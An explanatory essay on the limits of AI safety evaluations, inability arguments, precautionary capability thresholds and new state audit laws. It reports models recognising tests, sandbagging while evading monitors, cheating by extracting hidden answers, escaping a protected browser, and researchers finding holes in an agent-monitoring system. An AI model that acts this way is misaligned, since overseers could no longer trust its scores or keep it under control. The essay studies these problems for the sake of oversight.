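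A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Suppose a model recognises the test in 41.1% of 300 clean runs, and always behaves well when it does. Only about 177 runs are then informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to 1.7%. This correction is small, but it may be too small, because testers often learn of the awareness only when the model mentions it in its written reasoning. If the model recognised all 300 tests without mentioning it, the results would provide no evidence about its behaviour outside tests.

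Astra can also deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers instruct it to evade monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so without such instructions, but it makes a low score from a model like Astra weaker evidence of inability, even if the monitors raised no alarm.

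GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. In its June report on the model, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies as well. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Astra did misbehave much less in OpenAI's tests, which could mean either that it behaves better or that it is better at hiding misbehaviour. METR says that traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

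### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability argument, which says that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, whatever it or its users may want:

1. To cause the harm, the model would have to complete a certain task.
2. A model that could complete this task would pass a certain easier test.
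3. The model failed the test, although the evaluators tried as hard as anyone will while the conclusion is in force.
4. The model wasn't failing on purpose.

METR argued in roughly this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It had already found that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. It judged the new model to be a modest improvement, with no important changes in its architecture, its training incentives or the actions available to it. METR also estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes for this "50% time horizon". A model that often fails at tasks that take a few hours is unlikely to complete a research project that takes months.

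A critic can defeat the argument at any step. There may be another route to the harm, because a model that can't carry out an attack alone may still supply the part that a human attacker is missing. The test may not be easier for a model, since models sometimes fail at tasks that look simple and succeed at harder ones. The third premise fails if better elicitation draws more capability out of the model, and the fourth fails if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

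In an inability argument, errors that inflate a score do less damage than errors that lower it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, and built a new version of the test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Contamination weakens a claim that a model can do something, but not a claim that it can't, because a model that fails even with leaked answers is probably weak. However, a score of 100% can't support an inability argument, so evaluators need harder tests as models improve, and harder tests make the second premise less convincing. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model can't do much harder tasks, but failing one hard task shows little about whether it can do others.

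Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents inside four companies could have started "rogue deployments", in which they run without their developers' control. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones but didn't have the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

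### Three figures for one model

METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol as well. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
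| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

None of these treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task may have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

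METR still says it does not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model reaches the highest level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It cites the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. These reasons are sensible but weaker than a measurement. The trend comes from other models, and one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend. The scores came from the company under evaluation. METR's wording fits this evidence, because METR states a belief and doesn't claim that the model can't do these things.

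### "We cannot rule it out"

A developer has to choose its safeguards even when nobody can show that a dangerous ability is absent. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against the theft of its weights and against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required these protections. It applied them because it could not clearly rule this out, although it had done so for its earlier models.

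OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra on 7 August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

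After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that the model might reach the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. By then it had examples of the ability. Astra had found and used two unknown flaws during a test. In trials led by experts, it had also broken out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

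This sequence supports precaution. If OpenAI had waited for the examples, it would have spent those weeks developing a dangerous model under weaker controls. If a disaster would cost a thousand times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, they are worth having whenever its probability is above 0.1%. Requiring developers to have safeguards until they can rule out a danger also gives them a reason to test properly. If they needed safeguards only after someone demonstrated the danger, they could avoid them by testing badly.

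The argument against the phrase "rule out" is that it can make the threshold meaningless. If it means "prove impossible", no developer can rule out much about any capable model, and every new model will end up in the strictest category. Outsiders can then learn from the category how cautious the company is, but little about the model. Safeguards also burden ordinary users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity.

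In practice both companies use a standard weaker than proof. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, and Anthropic had ruled out the need for its stricter protections for earlier models. So "we cannot rule it out" does distinguish between models, but outsiders can't easily tell where the line is. A developer could fix this by stating in advance which test results, after how much elicitation, would count as ruling an ability out. The phrase would then mean that the model had done better than those results. The objection justifies demanding such a statement, but not waiting for proof of danger.

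### What happened to certified software

Governments faced some of these problems earlier with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of software and hardware. A vendor writes a document called a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the conditions in which people will use it, and a laboratory checks the product against it. The level on the certificate, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. A product with a higher level doesn't necessarily resist more threats.

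Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The requirements for the certificate assumed a well-managed community of users who were not hostile, so the certificate was accurate but didn't cover a machine that strangers could attack over the internet.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, called the world of such schemes "now moribund" in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook. He writes that they were meant to make risks more transparent but became a liability shield, particularly in the public sector and banking. An organisation that had bought a certified product could say it had done its duty, whether or not the product was secure.

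Anderson also describes how certificates become outdated. A testing laboratory in 2000 might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes, without testing for "bumping", a technique that had become a major threat by 2010. Insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, withdrew certificates as attacks improved, but American ones seemed reluctant to do so, perhaps for fear of lawsuits. An AI evaluation also becomes outdated when somebody finds a more effective prompt than the evaluators used.

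The effort behind a certificate also varies widely. According to Anderson, the US Food and Drug Administration's engineers had about half a day for each medical device and reviewed only the paperwork. He and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses. "We found no serious flaws" means something different in each case, so a report should state how much effort the evaluators put in.

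### What the new laws ask auditors to sign

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and make the most compute-intensive models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main safety section, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

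That section requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The auditor therefore attests mainly that the developer followed its own rules. The auditor could still sign if a model had a backdoor, as long as the developer had run all the tests in its framework and honestly reported that they found nothing.

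The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable in the circumstances. An unsupported claim that a system "cannot" do something would be hard to defend. "It did not, in 300 trials" is safer, though it could still mislead if the developer left out that the trials were easy. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred.

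California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may perform these audits. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's reporting standards if they cover the same subject matter.

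Auditors who register must also describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or reliability of their methods. For an auditor who looks for hidden behaviour, results from models with planted behaviour, including false alarms, would be an obvious basis. The law doesn't require a particular detection rate.

The other California law, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026), concerns "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating them. Nobody has to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording makes it harder to use an audit as the kind of shield Anderson describes,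 although a court could still give it a lot of weight.

None of these laws requires an auditor to certify that a model is incapable of something, which is sensible because an auditor could rarely support such a claim. But the public may mistake a signed audit of a company's procedures for a finding about its models.

Closer access can produce findings about the systems themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR has already done some work of this kind. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in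 March. These are "did" claims. The developer can check and fix each vulnerability, but the findings don't show how many remain.

Readers also need to know who could have blocked a report's publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For the Frontier Risk Report, the participating companies allowed more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. The Illinois law goes further and requires developers to publish the auditor's report. Developers can remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit.
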